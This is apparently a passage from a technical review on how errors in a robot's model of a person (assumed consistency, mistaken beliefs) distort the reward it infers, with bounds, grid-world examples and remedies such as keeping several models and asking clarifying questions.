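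$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi).$$

The left side is the squared error in the reward, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations. The right side is the divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward. This is because the likelihood falls off steeply on both sides of its peak, so the model would fit the person badly if the true parameters were far from the peak.

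The guarantee depends heavily on $\kappa$. In the carpet example, with *c* between 0 and 3 and an assumed $\beta$ of 1, $\kappa$ is about 0.09. If the divergence is 0.01, the typical error in *c* is then at most about 0.47. With an assumed $\beta$ of 5, $\kappa$ falls to 0.0016, because an answer model that assumes very consistent replies has almost no curvature where it is nearly certain of the reply. The limit on the error then rises to 3.5, which is useless because *c* can't be wrong by more than 3.

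Ordinary tasks can also break the condition. On one 3 × 3 grid, going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues derive further limits for people who are short-sighted or wrong about how the world works. If $\Delta$ is the largest total error in the probabilities the person assigns to an action's outcomes, the divergence is at most

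$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grids, the multiplier is 75,000. The formula shows that the error can't grow faster than in proportion, but it is far too loose to predict the size of the error.

The experiments were more encouraging, because in every test small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal or stop at a closer, less valuable spot. Some of these people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the robot had to infer where the landing pad was from players who misjudged the engine or were still learning.

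Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing a version of the game, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these people and gradually changed the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect one to this network. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is useful evidence that a better model helps with real mistakes, but the robot had only one unknown number to infer in each of these tests. With many unknown weights, different combinations could explain the same behaviour, and the analysis assumes that this doesn't happen.

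Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only under their extra conditions. A designer who can't check those conditions shouldn't rely on the guarantee.

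### A forbidden state the robot never asks about

A wrong belief model can be harder to notice than a wrong answer model, because it can stop the robot from asking at all. In their work on expectation alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the belief model is known, and the robot never asks whether to avoid a state that some optimal policy in that model visits.

A robot starts in the bottom left cell of a 2 × 2 grid and has to reach the top right. It can go through the top left cell, which has a rug, or the bottom right cell, which has tiles. Its only reward is for reaching the goal. The person doesn't want the robot on the rug but hasn't mentioned it, because they think a closed gate blocks that route. In fact the gate is open, and a laundry basket is blocking the tiles.

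| What the robot thinks the person believes | Best routes in that belief model | Status of the rug | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed (correct) | Tiles | Candidate forbidden state | Asks whether it must avoid the rug |
| The gate is open (wrong) | Tiles or rug | Not a candidate | Crosses the rug without asking |

With the correct belief model, the robot also asks whether it needs to visit the tiles. Once the person says it must avoid the rug, the robot concludes that it has no acceptable plan.

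With the wrong model of the person, the robot reasons that someone who knew about the open gate and minded the rug would have added a penalty, so it concludes that the person doesn't mind. Its plan visits every remaining candidate goal state, so it finds no conflict and asks no question whose answer could correct the mistake. Even without the laundry basket, it might choose the route over the rug, because both routes are equally good in its model.

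### Keeping several models

A robot can reduce these risks by keeping more than one model of the person. Suppose the robot in the mistaken-answer example thinks that $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. After the mistake, its belief that *c* is 1.8 rises to 84% instead of 98%. If the person then picks the carpet when asked the same question again, the belief returns to 50%. The robot also becomes 93% sure that $\beta$ is 1, because a consistent person would rarely contradict themselves.

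Using several values of $\beta$ needs no extra calibration questions, but it takes more computing. With five values instead of one, the robot has to compute five times as many answer probabilities to choose a question. It may also ask more questions before it is confident enough to stop.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes related methods for training language models, in which each person who gives feedback has their own $\beta$ and the program chooses whom to ask. It notes that many of these methods assume a person's expertise is the same in every context. These methods are only indirect evidence for robots, because a household robot has few people to choose from.

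With several belief models, the robot could list every state that at least one model makes a candidate. It would then ask about the rug as long as one of its models included the closed gate. Tulli and colleagues already combine candidates from several belief models this way, though only for places the person wants the robot to visit. In expectation alignment, each extra model of a 12 × 12 grid would add about three and a half minutes of tests. The robot still won't ask about the rug if every model in the set is wrong about the gate.

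### Learning the model from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make a model more accurate. Designers can add details such as a known bias by hand, or the program can learn from data how people behave.

Ghosal and colleagues learned only $\beta$. They gave simulated people four known reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. The robot then learned an unknown reward function almost as well as if it had known the true $\beta$, using five further pieces of feedback. Estimating $\beta$ took four times as much feedback as learning the unknown reward function, though the robot could reuse the estimate for later tasks.

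Fitting $\beta$ also helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ helped when they gave demonstrations using deliberately awkward controls, and when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone because people answered those almost perfectly, though they might do worse on harder questions.

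*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows why calibration needs its own data. The error in the estimated difference between two options has two parts. One part shrinks as people make more comparisons. The other is proportional to

$$\frac{|\hat\beta-\beta|}{\hat\beta},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate of $\beta$, and it shrinks only if that estimate improves. If $\hat\beta$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 1, this second part is 80% of the true difference. That is why the robot with thousands of answers still underestimated how much the person minded the carpet.

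A single $\beta$ may be too simple, since people find some questions harder than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers $\beta$ for answers that a cognitive bias is likely to distort. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns both the reward function and how people's consistency varies with context, which makes each harder to estimate. Both methods were designed for training language models, where programs can collect far more answers than one person would give a robot.

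A robot could also learn a predictor instead of using a theory, as in the driving test. A wrong theory would then no longer limit its performance, but it would need much more data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier attempts to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, which proved difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases.

### Noticing and testing errors

A robot can keep its model and check whether it explains what the person does. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes earlier methods that flag human input when none of the robot's hypotheses explains it well.

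The robot can check whether it has assumed too much consistency by asking the same question twice. In the example with the mistaken answer, a person with a $\beta$ of 5 would contradict themselves only about 3% of the time, compared with 43% for a person with a $\beta$ of 1. A contradiction is therefore strong evidence that the robot has assumed too much consistency. But the check requires an extra question and misses the problem more than half the time. It also doesn't reveal a stable bias, because a person who always overlooks the dirt gives the same answer twice.

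In such cases, the robot needs to ask about the suspected gap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with demonstrations in which a feature seems to have no effect. The person may not care about the feature or may not have paid attention to it, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone. It therefore describes in plain language what it thinks the person prefers, so that they can correct it. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* also looks for neglected features, but follows up by asking the person to compare motions. Both methods need extra computing to find the gap and some of the person's time to fill it.

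The same idea could protect against a wrong belief model. Before crossing the rug, the robot could ask, "Did you know that the gate is open?" If the person says no, the robot can correct its belief model, put the rug back on its list and ask whether it must avoid the rug. This takes two extra questions for one gate. In a house with many doors, the robot would have to limit such questions to beliefs that could change its list of candidates, and to find those beliefs it would have to run the tests again for each possible belief.
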